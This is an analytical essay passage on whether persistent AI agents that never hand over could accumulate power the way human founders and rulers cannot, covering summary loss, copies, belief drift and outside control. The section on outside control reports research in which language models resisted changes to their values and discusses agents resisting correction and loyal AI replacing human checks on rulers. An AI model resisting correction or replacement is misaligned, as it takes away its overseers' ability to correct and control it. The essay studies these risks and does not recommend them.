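Current agents do better at ordinary office work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted agents partway through 75 software repairs and had another agent finish each one. Successors with the full log of the first agent's actions needed 57 to 59 per cent fewer steps than those with only the files, and successors with summaries or structured notes needed 20 to 46 per cent fewer. The log raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. The notes raised it by less, and that gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

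Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found in *You don't need long context* that frequent summaries do little harm. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six sets of long tasks and forced a summary whenever the record passed a low limit. Compared with keeping the whole record, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. Even when the models had to summarise after every action, Opus repaired 70.2 per cent of faults in one set of software tasks, against 70.0 with the whole record, and Sol repaired 82.4 per cent, against 84.4.

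The kind of task probably explains most of the difference from Liu's results. In a software repair, the files preserve the work, and Belcak and colleagues showed the model the original task again after each summary. In Liu's games, only the note survived. A founder's knowledge of which customers pay late is more like the rules in Liu's games than a half-finished repair, because it takes many cases to learn.

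Belcak and colleagues accept that summaries lose information, and suggest keeping the complete record outside the model for the agent to search when needed. Their tests support part of this idea, because models that searched long documents did about as well as models that read everything at once, and often much better. But an agent can only search for something it knows to look for, and Liu's agents failed because they had not yet recognised what mattered. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes that the agent mark the parts of its record that it still needs. The paper claims that an agent could then work indefinitely without losing coherence, though marking also depends on judging correctly what will matter.

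Unlike a founder, an AI agent can keep a complete record of what it has seen and done. Storage costs little, and Liu recommends giving the raw record to whoever writes the next summary. The loss between sessions therefore results from how developers build current systems, and they could greatly reduce it.

### Copies that divide or compete

A persistent agent may run as many copies at once. Copying does not split its knowledge as inheritance splits a fortune, but the copies have to share money and computers. How well they share depends on their goals. Copies that all aim to make one particular company grow have no reason to quarrel, while copies that each aim to keep themselves running are rivals from the start. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for computer simulations of human brains, because people care about their own happiness and each copy would care about its own.

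Copies that begin with the same goal may also come to interpret it differently as their experiences diverge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central group of copies, started fresh for each decision, should interpret the goal and the others should defer to that group. A vote among copies can also correct random drift. If five copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that a majority drifts is about 0.9 per cent.

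If all five read the same persuasive email and respond in the same way, the chance is still 10 per cent. The trading experiments suggest this is a real danger, because the same kind of pressure pushed several different models in the same direction. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose giving each copy a different account of the situation, with the arguments in a different order.

An agent that remembers everything may also find it harder to keep its goal. The complete record preserved what Liu's agents had learned, but a record of past behaviour caused several of Menon's models to drift from their goal. Finnveden and colleagues propose having experienced agents do the work while fresh copies check it. None of these experiments tests whether such supervision works over a long period.

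### Outdated beliefs

A founder's success may depend on a good match between his ideas and his time, so an agent that preserved those ideas exactly could end up with outdated beliefs, as may have happened to the Norwegian heirs who had only worked in the family firm. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances because older scientists die and a generation with better ideas replaces them, and wonders whether moral progress works in the same way. Errors could also persist in Liu's chains. False statements about the rules were rare, but when a note from GPT-6.1 Sol contained one, the next note repeated it 60 per cent of the time and corrected it 16 per cent of the time.

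One reply is that an agent can have fixed goals and still change its beliefs. Liu's single agents did this, learning from round to round and doing better than the chains. But Finnveden and colleagues can't be sure that learning leaves goals unchanged, especially if a system's values are spread through its whole way of thinking, as they seem to be in people. As a fallback, they suggest the institution avoid ideas that might unsettle its values and, in the extreme case, stop technological progress altogether. An institution with no rivals could do that, but a company that stopped learning would lose its customers to competitors that kept learning.

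### Rivals that also persist

Listed companies disappear at a steady rate even without family succession, and a persistent agent in business would face the same competition. If its rivals also used persistent agents, persistence alone would give none an advantage. A rival that obtained a copy of the weights would get all of the agent's ability at once, which nobody can do with a human founder.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that new technology has often favoured some values over others. Agriculture, for example, probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy. But they argue that this matters only while groups are fairly evenly matched. A coalition that already dominated the world, with as many loyal AI systems as it needed, would not lose power to a small group with a better idea. MacAskill adds that a country might also hold its position without dominating others if defence became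 much easier than attack, or if countries built AI systems to enforce treaties between them.

These replies explain how an agent or institution might keep power it already had, but they don't show that persistence would help it gain that power. An agent that had to compete for power would need to be better than its rivals at something other than persisting.

### Outside control of a persistent agent

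A persistent agent might keep all its ability but gain little from it if a board or regulator had the power to refuse its decisions. A strong parliament similarly made a monarch's ability almost irrelevant to how the state fared.

Such constraints work only as long as those who impose them can enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers have fallen when soldiers and officials launched a coup or declined to stop one. This check would disappear if AI systems loyal to the ruler replaced those soldiers and officials. MacAskill imagines a regime that designs its citizens, most of them AI systems, to approve of it, so it doesn't need to watch them. Whether outside limits would bind a persistent agent therefore depends on how much it still needs the cooperation of people who are free to refuse.

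Developers also choose whether an agent persists. They can stop a system, change its instructions or replace it with a better one, and competition gives them good reason to do so. A company that had kept GPT-4o mini as its fund manager for continuity would have kept a model that drifted, while its competitors switched to models that did not. American and Danish family firms that hired professionals seem to have gained in a similar way.

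One reply is that some people will want persistence enough to accept its drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues note that several authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that more benign groups might want to fix a ban on certain weapons or a set of basic rights. Another reply is that an agent might resist replacement. Arike and colleagues cite research in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. If so, developers who gave an agent firmly held goals would find it harder to change those goals later.

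### The argument from human history

Some people argue that history gives little reason to expect highly intelligent AI to dominate the world, because the cleverest people rarely rule, and those who gain great wealth or power seldom hold it for long. This argument applies to an AI agent that never hands over only if something other than death and weak heirs stopped these people.

Losses at hand-offs could in principle greatly slow the growth of a family's fortune. Suppose a fortune grows by 5 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 2 per cent. Over 300 years, its share of the economy would increase about 6,000-fold. If the family lost half of the fortune at a hand-off every 30 years, the share would increase only about sixfold. But this calculation assumes that nothing else would interrupt the 5 per cent growth for three centuries, and most companies do not survive for even one.

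Evidence on rulers suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways before old age can end their rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only about four more years. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they also cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both claims can be true, because a regime that outlives its leader may change direction sharply when he dies, even if most leaders lose power earlier.

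Business founders also face limits within their own lifetimes. Decades before any heir takes over, a founder at the height of his powers still has to beat competitors and persuade staff. Very few founders dominate even their own industry, and hand-offs cannot explain why the others don't. History is therefore still evidence that intelligence alone does not bring dominance, and hand-offs weaken that evidence only as far as they explain the limits on human power. For the average dictator, hand-offs seem to account for about four years.

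There is much less historical evidence about copying, because no human leader has been able to fill an army or a company with people who shared his exact goals and abilities, as Stalin does in MacAskill's example. Copying is therefore a better argument than the absence of heirs for thinking that AI could dominate where clever people have failed.
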